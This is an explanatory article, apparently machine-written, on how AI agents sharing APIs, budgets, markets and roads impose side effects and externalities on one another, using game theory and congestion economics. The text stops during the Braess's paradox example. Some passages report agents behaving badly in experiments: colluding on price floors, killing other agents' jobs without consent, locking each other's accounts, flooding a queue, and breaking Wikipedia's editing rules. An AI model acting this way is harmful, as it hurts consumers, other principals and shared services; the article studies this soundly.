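# Side effects of AI agents on other AI agents in a shared environment

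## How agents in a shared environment affect one another

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. When several agents use the same road, market, network or codebase, one agent's actions can make the others' tasks slower, more expensive or impossible. AI safety researchers study such consequences as side effects, mostly with a single agent in mind. Side effects are closely related to externalities, a much older term from economics. Both can occur without malice or malfunction.

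### Two agents and one API

An API (application programming interface) lets one program ask another for data or work. Suppose an airline's fare API answers at most 100 calls a minute across all users and rejects the rest. Agent A works for a travel agency that wants to know about fare changes immediately, so A calls the API 90 times a minute. Agent B works for a different company and needs 40 answered calls a minute to book a complicated group trip.

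In one minute, agent A sends 90 calls and agent B sends 40 to an API that answers at most 100. If both spread their calls evenly over the minute, the API answers about 69 of A's and 31 of B's. If A sends all of its calls at the start of the minute, the API answers only 10 of B's. B fails in both cases, even though both agents followed their instructions.

The travel agency is A's principal, meaning the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. What A pursues on the agency's behalf is its objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the objective takes the form of a reward, a number that the agent receives after each action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state of the world. The value function gives the reward that an agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows its policy:

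V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here s is the current state, r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Agents built on language models usually get written instructions instead of a reward, but the same terms describe them well enough.

Suppose A earns one point for each answered poll, and B earns one point for each minute in which it gets all 40 of its answers. A earns about 69 points a minute by polling 90 times, compared with 50 if it polled 50 times. The extra polling cuts B's reward from one point a minute to zero, but A's reward does not reflect that loss. If A keeps polling at this rate, the value of B's position is zero.

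B's failure is a side effect of A's polling, meaning a change that A's task did not require and A's objective does not include. It is also an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the one who chose the action and that the chooser does not take into account. Economists further distinguish technological externalities, which directly change what others can do, from pecuniary ones, which affect others only through prices. Side effects are often externalities, but if A fills its own principal's disk with old fare data, that is only a side effect, because the cost falls on A's own principal. Externalities can also be beneficial. For example, A's constant polling might keep the airline's cache fresh, so that B's calls return faster when they get through.

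*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident similar to the API example. On April 15, 2026, the team started 11 copies of the coding agent Claude Code at once, all on one API key. Three failed because of dropped connections or server errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). The API had enough capacity to serve all 11 one after another, and according to the team, starting them five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. In the team's simulations, groups of five agents ran without trouble, but in uncoordinated groups of ten or more, between 72% and 100% of the agents failed. The simulations assume that an agent stops at the first error it cannot recover from, so agents that kept retrying would presumably fail less often. All 11 agents also had the same principal, who paid for the wasted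 tokens, whereas in the API example an unrelated party pays.

OpenAI's agents may have affected unrelated users in May 2026, when the Wikidata Query Service, a public tool for searching Wikimedia's open database, suffered a partial outage. The Wikimedia Foundation later said that heavy traffic from the agents may have contributed, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation also described agent activity as a drain on web platforms with already limited resources. This case is less clear-cut than A and B because the cause remains uncertain and the agents were not blameless, as they also broke Wikipedia's rules on automated editing.

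### Why a task-only objective is indifferent to everything else

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) largely introduced side effects as a research topic in AI safety. It listed them as one of its five problems and credited an earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents". In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage, and no designer will list them all.

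An objective that mentions only the box gives the vase a weight of exactly zero, not just a low one. The room gets the same score whether the vase is intact or broken, so even the smallest gain on the task, such as a second saved or a shorter path, is enough to favor breaking it. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

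The argument about the vase applies equally to another agent's work. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid world in which two agents must each collect wood, a hammer and the only key to a factory, make a box there, and leave. Each step costs a point. When the first agent was trained only on its own reward, it learned to leave with the key, so the second agent could not make its box.

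| First agent's behaviour | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Returns the key on the way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |

The first agent saved one point by keeping the key, which lost the second agent 90 points. The loss was this large partly because of the design. The second agent follows a fixed routine, so it keeps waiting for the key and takes a 100-point penalty for never finishing. A smaller penalty would have reduced the loss, but the first agent would still have kept the key because doing so saved it a point.

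Writing better objectives helps only up to a point. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. The paper points out that they can occur even when the objective matches what the user wants, because the agent's knowledge of its surroundings is incomplete. Agent A fits this description, since the travel agency does want fast news of fares and A may not know that B exists. The paper also notes that side effects are harder to identify at design time when they don't harm the agent's own task. The agency gets its fare alerts, so it has no reason to look for a failed group booking at another company.

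Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average because the present state of the world tends to reflect what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to make things worse. When a shared resource is near its limit, there is also a more direct reason to expect harm, because a call that the API answers for A is a call it cannot answer for B. Amodei and colleagues also treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, which are what ultimately matter. They write, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." On that view, an agent would ideally understand the interests of everyone around it and avoid harming them. That is a demanding requirement for an agent that checks fares, and much of the later research takes the less ambitious approach of adding a penalty for side effects to the agent's objective.

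### When each agent's best choice leaves both worse off

So far only A has had a choice. Now each agent can either pace its calls (50 a minute for A, 40 for B) or flood the API with 90 a minute. If both pace, 90 calls arrive each minute and the API answers them all. If only A floods, 130 arrive, and if only B floods, 140 arrive. If both flood, 180 arrive and the API rejects 80 of them, so both agents lose time detecting the failures and trying again.

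The table below gives the resulting delays in minutes. The numbers are illustrative and come from *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia. In the slides, the delays are in milliseconds, and two network users each choose between internet software that backs off and a defective version that does not.

| | B paces | B floods |
|---|---|---|
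| **A paces** | A waits 1, B waits 1 (total 2) | A waits 4, B waits 0 (total 4) |
| **A floods** | A waits 0, B waits 4 (total 4) | A waits 3, B waits 3 (total 6) |

If B paces, A waits one minute by pacing and none by flooding. If B floods, A waits four minutes by pacing and three by flooding. A does better by flooding whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore flood and wait three minutes each, when they would have waited one minute each if both had paced.

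The bottom right cell is a Nash equilibrium. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) defined an equilibrium point as a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In every other cell, at least one agent would gain by switching. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their options. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome for the players. Nash's theory also assumes that players act independently, without collaborating or communicating, which describes A and B fairly well but not every pair of agents.

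Total cost, or social cost, is the sum of what all the agents bear. It is 2 when both pace and 6 when both flood, so the equilibrium here has the highest total cost in the table. Whatever the other agent is doing, an agent that switches from pacing to flooding saves itself one minute and makes the other lose three. Those three minutes are the externality, and the switcher bases its decision only on the minute it saves.

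Adding up agents' losses assumes that a minute lost by one is comparable to a minute lost by another. This is a problem when rewards are on different scales, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge for their own method. Pareto dominance is a weaker test that avoids the problem. *Pareto Optimality*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, says that one outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and strictly better for at least one. The outcome in which both agents pace dominates the one in which both flood, and showing this requires no addition. Jackson and colleagues explain that the network users' game is the Prisoner's Dilemma with different characters.

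A and B can behave this way without being hostile. A self-interested agent, in the sense of the UBC slides, acts on its own description of which states of the world it likes. It may have no wish to harm others, and it may even care about them. Sharing a resource also doesn't always produce this trap. If flooding by both delayed each agent by five minutes instead of three, pacing would be the better reply to a flood, since the delay would be four minutes instead of five. The game would then have three equilibria. In two of them, one agent floods and the other paces. In the third, each agent floods at random half of the time and waits two and a half minutes on average. The table alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents would reach.

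Experiments with current models confirm that separate agents can produce poor results for the group, though not always for the reason in the table. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers their own agent and had the agents share an overnight budget of API tokens too small for all their jobs. Each run's score was the value of the finished work as a percentage of the best achievable value. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone scored 64%. Separate agents scored 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they could not.

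Much of the loss in those figures seems to come from no agent taking charge of priorities, rather than from every agent taking too much, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for another model, Claude Sonnet 5. Lower scores were associated with lower participation and with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

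The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on totals alone, since they can rise even when some researchers' jobs are killed. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT models and on Alibaba's Qwen often killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

### Congestion, crowding, depletion and feedback

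Agents can interfere with one another through several mechanisms, and a single incident may involve more than one. Congestion, as in the API example, occurs when each additional user of a resource makes it slower or less reliable for existing users. Crowding occurs when similar agents reason alike and choose the same option. In an experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents that had all read the same warning jammed one road and left the other nearly empty. Depletion occurs when one agent uses up part of a common stock, such as a month's allowance of tokens, and what it took remains unavailable to the others even after it stops. Feedback occurs when agents respond to each other. If A and B both meet every rejection with two new calls, traffic keeps climbing although neither has more work to do.

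## What counts as a side effect on another agent

The airline's API rejected B's requests because A had filled it with polling requests. If the airline sold API calls to the highest bidder, A could shut B out by paying more, and B's booking would also fail. Economists treat these two cases very differently, and they have a practical reason to. Almost everything an agent does affects someone, so an agent that had to avoid every effect on others could not buy a ticket.

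### Delaying another agent and outbidding it

Crowding out B's calls is a technological externality, while outbidding B is a pecuniary one. *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* (Medema, 2020) traces the distinction to the economist Jacob Viner's work in the early 1930s. Tibor Scitovsky sharpened it in 1954 with the idea of "direct interdependence", in which one party's actions affect another without passing through the market. He held that without direct interdependence, a competitive economy reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no other feasible outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

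A small example shows why price effects might do no overall damage. Suppose the airline charges 10 cents a call and B buys 40 calls. A's demand then pushes the price to 11 cents, and B buys only 39. B pays 39 cents more for those calls. It also loses at most another cent by giving up a call that was worth between 10 and 11 cents to it and used to cost 10. The airline collects 40 cents more for the same 40 calls, one of which now goes to A, who values it at 11 cents or more. B is worse off by up to 40 cents, but the airline and A together gain at least that much.

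Greenwald and Stiglitz give the general form of this argument in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), before arguing against it. Sellers gain what buyers lose from a higher price. Changes in who buys what cause almost no loss if the price change is small, because buyers were already close to indifferent about the last unit they bought. This argument doesn't apply to a free API, because nobody receives a payment that offsets B's failed booking and nothing directs the calls to whoever needs them more.

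The argument requires that buyers and sellers take prices as given, that prices reflect what resources could earn elsewhere, and that supply equals demand. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, add that markets must be complete, which means that people can trade everything they care about, including protection against each possible future. The argument also uses willingness to pay as the measure of need, so a rich principal's mild curiosity can outweigh a poor one's emergency. Even if the argument holds, B still loses, because the conclusion is only that B's loss is a transfer.

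The same 90 calls can therefore cause a technological externality if the API is free, or a pecuniary one if the airline sells calls at a market price. Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, argues that "externality" has always been a residual concept, a name for whatever economists' idea of the market leaves out. On that account, A's designer cannot classify A's side effects without knowing how the airline allocates its calls.

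In 1954, Scitovsky thought technological externalities between firms were rare. According to Medema, Scitovsky could find only two examples that fitted his definition, and one was a resource that anyone can use for free but that is limited in supply. Free APIs and public databases fit that description fairly well, and AI agents normally work with resources like these.

### When price effects cause waste

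Greenwald and Stiglitz accept the transfer argument for an ideal economy but deny that it describes a real one. They say that "for practical purposes, all economies" have incomplete markets and imperfect information. In such economies, a change in price also changes something else that people care about but that has no separate price, such as the average quality of goods or the length of a queue.

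Suppose many agents rent servers and can observe only the average reliability of the machines on offer. When A's demand raises the price, some owners enter the market and others leave, which changes the average reliability for every renter. The higher price is a transfer to the owners, but the change in reliability is not a transfer, because no one is paid for an improvement or charged for a decline.

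Greenwald and Stiglitz turn this into a test. Start from an economy without taxes, introduce a very small tax t, and compensate every household so that it is exactly as well off as before. The revenue R that the government has left over then changes by

dR/dt = Π − B

Here Π is the change in firms' profits caused by the shift in the unpriced variables, per unit of tax, and B is the extra money households need to stay as well off after the same shift. The price effects have cancelled out. If Π and B differ, a small tax or subsidy would leave a surplus without making anyone worse off, so the original outcome was inefficient. The two would be equal only by coincidence, unless the unpriced variables don't respond to the tax.

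Greenwald and Stiglitz argue that one agent's effect on prices matters even in a huge market. The agent barely moves the price, but the change affects a correspondingly large number of people, so the total effect does not shrink to zero as the economy grows.

The waste can be small. Lee and Zeckhauser built an example with two groups of producers, two goods and two equally likely states of the world. Each group is productive in one state and unproductive in the other, and neither can buy insurance. Producers protect themselves by putting too much effort into the state in which they are unproductive. If everyone took more risk, each person's expected utility would rise from 1.2091 to 1.2106, about 0.1%. In a second example with different numbers, producers take too much risk instead of too little.

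These results make it hard to dismiss price effects on principle, but they do little to help an agent decide whether to place a bid. The waste may be small, and even its direction depends on details the agent is unlikely to know. A reasonable default is to count delays and lost access as side effects, but not ordinary price changes. This default is weakest where other agents have commitments they cannot insure. If B has already bought 30 of the 40 seats it needs, a jump in the price of the last ten can make the first 30 worthless. Forced sales in a falling market can spread losses in a similar way.

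### Sellers that spare each other

The transfer argument also assumes competition, and AI agents do not always compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reported an experiment with a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each set a price and buyers go to the cheapest. Standard theory predicts that sellers with equal costs who meet only once will undercut each other until the price is down to cost.

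Anthropic ran the game several times, with between three and eight agents. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all paid 10 wholesale and that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate on who would serve which niche. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

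The two conditions correspond to two kinds of collusion that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes. In explicit collusion, agents discuss their strategy, while in tacit collusion, each agent works out from the others' behavior that competing aggressively doesn't benefit it.

Anthropic's evidence is much stronger for explicit collusion. An agreed price floor is collusion by any definition. Matching prices are ambiguous, because sellers with equal costs would also reach the same price by competing as hard as they could. How far the price lies above 10 would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic gives no figures for that.

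Other studies do report prices or margins. The main example in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models and had no channel to communicate with each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language-model agents that were told to value future profit highly. Two such agents priced 22% above the competitive level, three priced 36% above it, four 11% and five 3%. Agents that gave most weight to immediate profit priced competitively, as did pairs in which a language model faced a simpler learning algorithm, apparently because the simpler algorithm could not interpret the language model's cooperative pricing. Tacit collusion therefore seems to need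 few sellers and similar agents that value future profit. A private channel may make the number of sellers matter less, but Anthropic's report does not break its results down by group size.

The harm to buyers is easy to calculate in a made-up case. Suppose 100 buyers each want one unit, and each unit costs the sellers 10. Sixty of the buyers value a unit at 15, and the other 40 value it at 12.

| Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
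|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (competition) | 100 | 0 | 380 | 380 |
| 15 (agreed floor) | 60 | 300 | 0 | 300 |

The floor moves 300 from buyers to sellers, which is a transfer. The other 80 disappears, because 40 buyers go without something that was worth more to them than it cost to supply.

In the API problem, A and B would both do better if they held back, and their restraint would harm no one else. Colluding sellers also do better by holding back, but their customers pay more. This matters for any method that teaches agents to be considerate, because undercutting a rival reduces the rival's profit, and an agent penalized for other sellers' losses would have a reason to keep its price up. In the example, an agent that counted only sellers would register a gain of 300 from the price floor. It would have to count the buyers too to register the loss of 80. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make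 the general point that a positive effect for one agent may be a negative effect for another.

### Attacks and broken rules

Anthropic's researchers also asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with programs that polled it 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

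The agents were trying to get their own jobs through, though to the system's operator this would look much like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately overwhelms a server. A useful test is whether an agent's plan would still succeed if the other agents came to no harm. An agent in the queue would have been just as successful if everyone else's jobs had gone through too, so the others' failures were a side effect. In another of Anthropic's experiments, coding agents with conflicting instructions disabled each other's accounts. Each agent's plan worked only if the other was locked out, so the lockout was not a side effect.

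The agents that killed other agents' jobs in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues are harder to classify. They presumably did not want the jobs to fail for its own sake, but they stopped them to free up tokens, so the harm was intended as a means to an end and was not a by-product. Extra capacity would probably have removed their reason for doing this, as it would have in the queue. It would not have helped the coding agents, which had been told to rewrite the same program in different languages.

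Whether A breaks a rule is also a separate question from how A affects B. Suppose B has reserved ten seats on a flight for a group, and A cancels the reservation and takes the seats. Or suppose B has reserved nothing, and A buys the last ten free seats a moment before B tries to. B's group misses the flight in both cases, but only the cancellation takes away something B was entitled to.

Harm and rule-breaking can also occur separately. If A exceeds the API's limit when no one else is using it, A breaks a rule without harming other users. If the airline allows free 24-hour holds, A can hold 30 seats to keep its options open and release 29 the next day. This breaks no rule but may ruin several other bookings. A designer can fairly easily stop agents from cancelling each other's reservations by denying them permission to change bookings that are not theirs. But no permission system can prevent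 some agents from missing out on the last free seats, because there aren't enough for everyone.

### Harm in both directions

The seat example depends on B being entitled to keep its reservation. Without that entitlement, it is hard to say which agent is harming the other. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that people misunderstand these situations when they see A harming B and ask only how to restrain A, because "to avoid the harm to B would inflict harm on A". If the airline limits A to 60 calls a minute, B gets its 40 answers, but the travel agency learns about fare changes later.

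Coase took many of his examples from English court cases. In *Bryant v. Lefever*, a man's neighbours rebuilt their house in 1876 with a much higher wall and stacked timber on the roof. This blocked the flow of air, and his chimneys began to smoke whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded him £40. The appeal judges overturned the award and held that he had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so close to the wall. Coase thought both sides had caused it, since it took both the wall and the fires to put smoke in the house.

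The API case has the same structure. A's 90 calls and B's 40 would each fit within the limit of 100 on their own. Calling A the injurer assumes that B was entitled to its 40 answers. Courts have not always given such an entitlement to whoever came first. In *Sturges v. Bridgman*, a confectioner had used noisy machinery for decades before a doctor built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, and the court ruled for the doctor.

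Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the choice of entitlement would not affect how people use the resource. In his example, a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not, the farmer will offer up to $3 for its removal, so keeping it means giving up that $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. The entitlement determines who pays, and the parties must know who holds it before they can trade.

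Suppose fast polling is worth $2 a minute to the travel agency and the booking is worth $5 a minute to B's company. If A has the right to poll, B's company can pay the agency $3 a minute to slow A down, and both gain. If B has the right to its 40 answers, B's company would want at least $5 a minute to give them up, which the agency will not pay, so A slows down under either rule.

People do sometimes bargain over side effects. In a standard textbook externality, which James Meade introduced in 1952, bees feed on a neighbour's apple blossom without the beekeeper paying for it. Medema notes that real beekeepers and orchard owners often have contracts covering this. But they know who their neighbours are. Coase called costless bargaining "very unrealistic" and listed what a deal requires: finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Software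 agents can exchange offers quickly, which might make some of these steps easier. Still, A doesn't know that B exists, and a popular API may have thousands of users. When no deal is possible, who gets the calls depends on the initial entitlement.

Some entitlements can be better than others even though the harm is reciprocal. Coase judged them by the total value of production, which in the example favours B's company because the booking is worth more. Others might prefer equal shares, or priority for emergencies. Designers of side-effect penalties make a similar choice, often without discussing it, when they pick a baseline for measuring an agent's effects. If the baseline is a world in which A does nothing, every call that A takes from B counts against A, but if A polls as usual in the baseline, B is the newcomer taking calls from A.

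### Whose loss counts

So far, "B's loss" could have meant the drop in B's reward, the damage to B's principal, or harm to B itself.

Reward is the easiest of these to put into a formula. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use other agents' value functions as a proxy for their welfare and their continued ability to act. Their agent needs only a set of possible value functions and the probability of each, not the number of other agents. This is practical, but any mistake in the other agents' objectives carries over into the measure. Suppose B's company has cancelled the group trip and forgotten to switch B off. B's reward still falls whenever a call fails, although no one is worse off.

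The opposite error is more worrying, since an agent can score well while its principal loses. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso on shopping agents built on language models. Online platforms and sellers can each learn to exploit these agents' biases, without any agreement between them, and leave consumers worse off. If a shopping agent's reward depends only on completing the purchase, its value function will not reflect this loss.

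The principal's interest avoids both problems and fits the concept of an externality better, because the cost to people and organisations is what ultimately matters. It also explains why the 11 coding agents that Agyemang and colleagues started on one API key are a doubtful case, since the agents shared a principal and their failures were more a matter of poor management than of harm to others. However, A usually cannot observe what B's principal wants. It may see only rejected calls and cannot tell whether they were for a medical flight or for a reseller hoarding tickets. Some interests arguably deserve little protection even when known, such as the interest that the colluding sellers' principals had in the price floor. Some of the people affected, such as human customers who shop for themselves, have no agent whose reward could represent them.

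Whether an AI agent could also have interests of its own is an open question. If some agents can suffer or be deprived of something that matters to them, then blocking or shutting one down could be a loss for it even if its principal did not mind. The agent's reward would not necessarily measure that loss, because designers choose the reward for training and could double it without making the agent's life any better. An agent with interests might not care about a failed API call but care a great deal about something that never affects its reward.

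## Congestion on roads, networks and shared services

Delay is one of the easier losses to measure, and economists and computer scientists developed a theory of it long before AI agents existed. The theory applies to cars on a road and to programs sharing a server. It describes how much delay each user causes the others, what outcome results when users act in their own interest, and how much worse that outcome can be than the best possible one.

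### Congestion games

A congestion game is a game in which the cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal introduced these games in 1973. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives a modern definition, in which each player has a list of combinations of resources that would serve its purpose. The player picks one, and its total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources in it. For a driver, the resources are stretches of road and each combination is a route to work. For an AI agent, the resources might be servers, and each combination a set of servers that can do the job.

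Ezaki and colleagues tested language-model commuters in a simple congestion game. Fifty commuters choose between two identical roads, and a road with n commuters takes 20 + 80n/50 minutes. Each additional commuter adds 1.6 minutes to everyone's journey on that road. With 25 commuters on each road, every journey takes 60 minutes.

Suppose 30 commuters start on one road and 20 on the other. The crowded road takes 68 minutes and the emptier one takes 52. A commuter who switches to the emptier road becomes the 21st driver there and takes 53.6 minutes, saving 14.4. Others have a similar reason to switch, but each switch changes everyone's travel time, so it isn't obvious that the switching ever stops.

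Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium always exists, and the standard argument uses a number called the potential:

Φ = sum over all resources of c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n)

Here c(k) is the cost of a resource when it has k users, and n is the number of users it has now. If the users arrived at each road one at a time and each wrote down the travel time on arrival, Φ would be the sum of all the times they wrote down.

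Now let one player leave resource a, which has n users, and join resource b, which has m.

1. The player used to pay the cost of a with n users and now pays the cost of b with m + 1 users. Its own cost changes by c_b(m + 1) − c_a(n).
2. In Φ, the sum for a loses its last term, c_a(n), and the sum for b gains a new term, c_b(m + 1). Nothing else changes, so Φ also changes by c_b(m + 1) − c_a(n).
3. A move that saves the player 14.4 minutes therefore lowers Φ by exactly 14.4.
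4. There are only finitely many ways to distribute the players, so Φ cannot keep falling forever. When no single move can lower it, no player can gain by moving, and the players have reached a Nash equilibrium.

The same steps work for whole routes, because any road on both the old and the new route has the same number of users before and after the switch.

In the example, Φ starts at 2,080. Five commuters move in turn and save 14.4, 11.2, 8, 4.8 and 1.6 minutes. This lowers Φ to 2,040 and leaves 25 commuters on each road. A sixth commuter would lose 1.6 minutes by moving. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) proves that, for two identical queues, a split is an equilibrium if and only if the numbers in the queues differ by at most one.

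The argument assumes that players move one at a time. If all 30 commuters on the crowded road switch on the same morning, all 50 end up on the other road and travel for 100 minutes, and the next day they may all switch back. In experiments by Ezaki and colleagues, language-model commuters sometimes did almost exactly this.

The standard congestion game assumes that crowding affects all users of a resource equally. In practice, a delay that barely affects one agent may ruin another's task. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) studies games in which each player chooses one resource and has its own payoff for each level of crowding. An equilibrium still exists, but players who take turns switching to their best option can cycle without reaching one. From any starting point, some sequence of these switches leads to an equilibrium, but the players may not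 follow it.

### What one more user costs the others

The potential Φ counts the delay that each user met on arrival but not the delay that later users added, so it is lower than the total travel time. At the equal split, Φ is 2,040, while the 50 commuters together spend 3,000 minutes on the road.

A little algebra separates the delay a user bears from the delay it causes. If a resource has n users, each pays c(n), so the total is n·c(n). Without the last user, n − 1 users would each pay c(n − 1). The last user therefore raises the total by

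n·c(n) − (n − 1)·c(n − 1) = c(n) + (n − 1)·(c(n) − c(n − 1))

The first term on the right is the user's own cost. The rest, (n − 1)·(c(n) − c(n − 1)), is the marginal external cost, the total extra cost that one more user imposes on all the others. With 25 commuters on each road, a commuter travels for 60 minutes and lengthens 24 other journeys by a hardly noticeable 1.6 minutes each, a total of 38.4 minutes.

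The equal split is not wasteful despite those 38.4 minutes, because if a commuter changed roads, 24 people would each save 1.6 minutes, but 25 others and the commuter who moved would each lose 1.6. Waste arises when someone has an alternative that burdens others less. Suppose a commuter could work from home and would make the trip only if it took less than 70 minutes. At 60 minutes the commuter travels, although the trip uses 98.4 minutes of the commuters' combined time, more than the 70 that would justify it. An AI agent deciding whether to poll a busy server once more faces a similar choice.

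For traffic made up of very many tiny users, *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives the full marginal cost as ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x), where x is the amount of traffic and ℓ(x) is the delay it causes. The second term is again the external part. Under mild conditions, selfish users would reach the best possible traffic pattern if each of them faced this whole sum and not just ℓ(x). Congestion tolls are based on this idea.

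### How inefficient an equilibrium can be

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example of waste. *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* (Roughgarden, 2002) works through a version in which drivers choose between a wide road and a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes an hour if all the traffic uses it, half an hour if half does, and so on in proportion.

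The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so every driver takes it and travels for an hour. If half of the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still travel for an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, and no driver would be worse off. The average travel time at equilibrium is therefore 4/3 of the lowest possible average. Drivers overuse the narrow road because each one ignores the delay they cause to the others. At the even split, a driver on the narrow road spends 30 minutes there and adds a total of 30 minutes to the other drivers' trips, which together equal the hour on the wide road.

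The price of anarchy is the largest value that this ratio can take in a whole class of games. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it is exactly 4/3 for networks of any size, provided that delays grow linearly with traffic and each user is a negligible part of the total. Pigou's two roads already reach this maximum. Roughgarden later showed that two parallel roads also produce the worst ratio for many other types of delay. The worst ratio therefore depends much more on how steeply delays grow with traffic than on how complicated the network is.

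The ratio is higher for discrete users, each of whom adds a noticeable amount of traffic. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, proved that with linear delays the ratio is exactly 5/2 for users of equal size and about 2.618 for users of unequal size. The table compares Roughgarden's values for tiny users with those Paccagnan and colleagues list for discrete users of equal size.

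| Delay as a function of traffic | Tiny users | Discrete users |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| Quadratic | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| Cubic | 1.90 | 41.54 |

Awerbuch and colleagues use a four-user example to show where the 5/2 comes from. Suppose four agents each need to send a file between servers U, V and W. A file takes as many seconds to cross a link as there are files using it, except that links to U take no time.

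| Agent's task | Direct route | Time if all go direct | Detour | Time if all take the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U to V | U–V | 1 | U–W–V | 3 |
| U to W | U–W | 1 | U–V–W | 3 |
| V to W | V–W | 1 | V–U–W | 2 |
| W to V | W–V | 1 | W–U–V | 2 |
| **Total** | | **4** | | **10** |

When all four take the detour, none of them can gain by switching alone. For example, if the agent going from U to V switched to the direct link, it would be the third user there and would still need three seconds. A tiny user would gain by switching, because it would not slow down the link by joining it.

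This equilibrium is fragile, since every agent in it is indifferent between the two routes. If the agent going from U to V switched anyway, the agent going from U to W would gain by switching too, and soon all four would be on their direct routes. That outcome is also an equilibrium, and it is the best one possible. The price of anarchy describes the worst equilibrium, which agents may be unlikely to reach. The worst networks for discrete users also tend to change with the number of users. For thousands of small agents on one fixed network with linear delays, 4/3 is probably a better guide than 5/2.

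All these bounds rest on some strong assumptions:

- The users have reached an equilibrium. Agents that crowd onto one road while the other is nearly empty have not, so no such bound limits their losses. Paccagnan and colleagues' values do extend to a looser condition, under which no user would have done better on average by sticking to one fixed choice.
- Users know the delays. Roughgarden and Tardos call it unrealistic that users can measure the delay on a route with perfect precision, and they examine what happens if users notice only larger differences.
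- The amount of traffic is fixed. The bounds compare ways to route it, and say nothing about whether some of it should have stayed at home.
- A minute of delay counts the same for everyone.

Roughgarden and Tardos showed that if delay can grow with traffic in any way, total delay at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible total by any factor. They also proved that when each user controls a negligible share of the traffic, total delay at equilibrium is no greater than it would be if a planner routed twice as much traffic optimally. Awerbuch and colleagues point out that when individual users control larger shares, no fixed multiple of the traffic gives such a guarantee for all polynomial delays.

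### Braess's paradox

Adding capacity to a network can make congestion worse. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) traces this finding to a 1968 paper by the mathematician Dietrich Braess. In a common version of the example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B.

| Stretch of road | Time in minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | number of drivers on it ÷ 100 |
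| A to End | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to End | number of drivers on it ÷ 100 |

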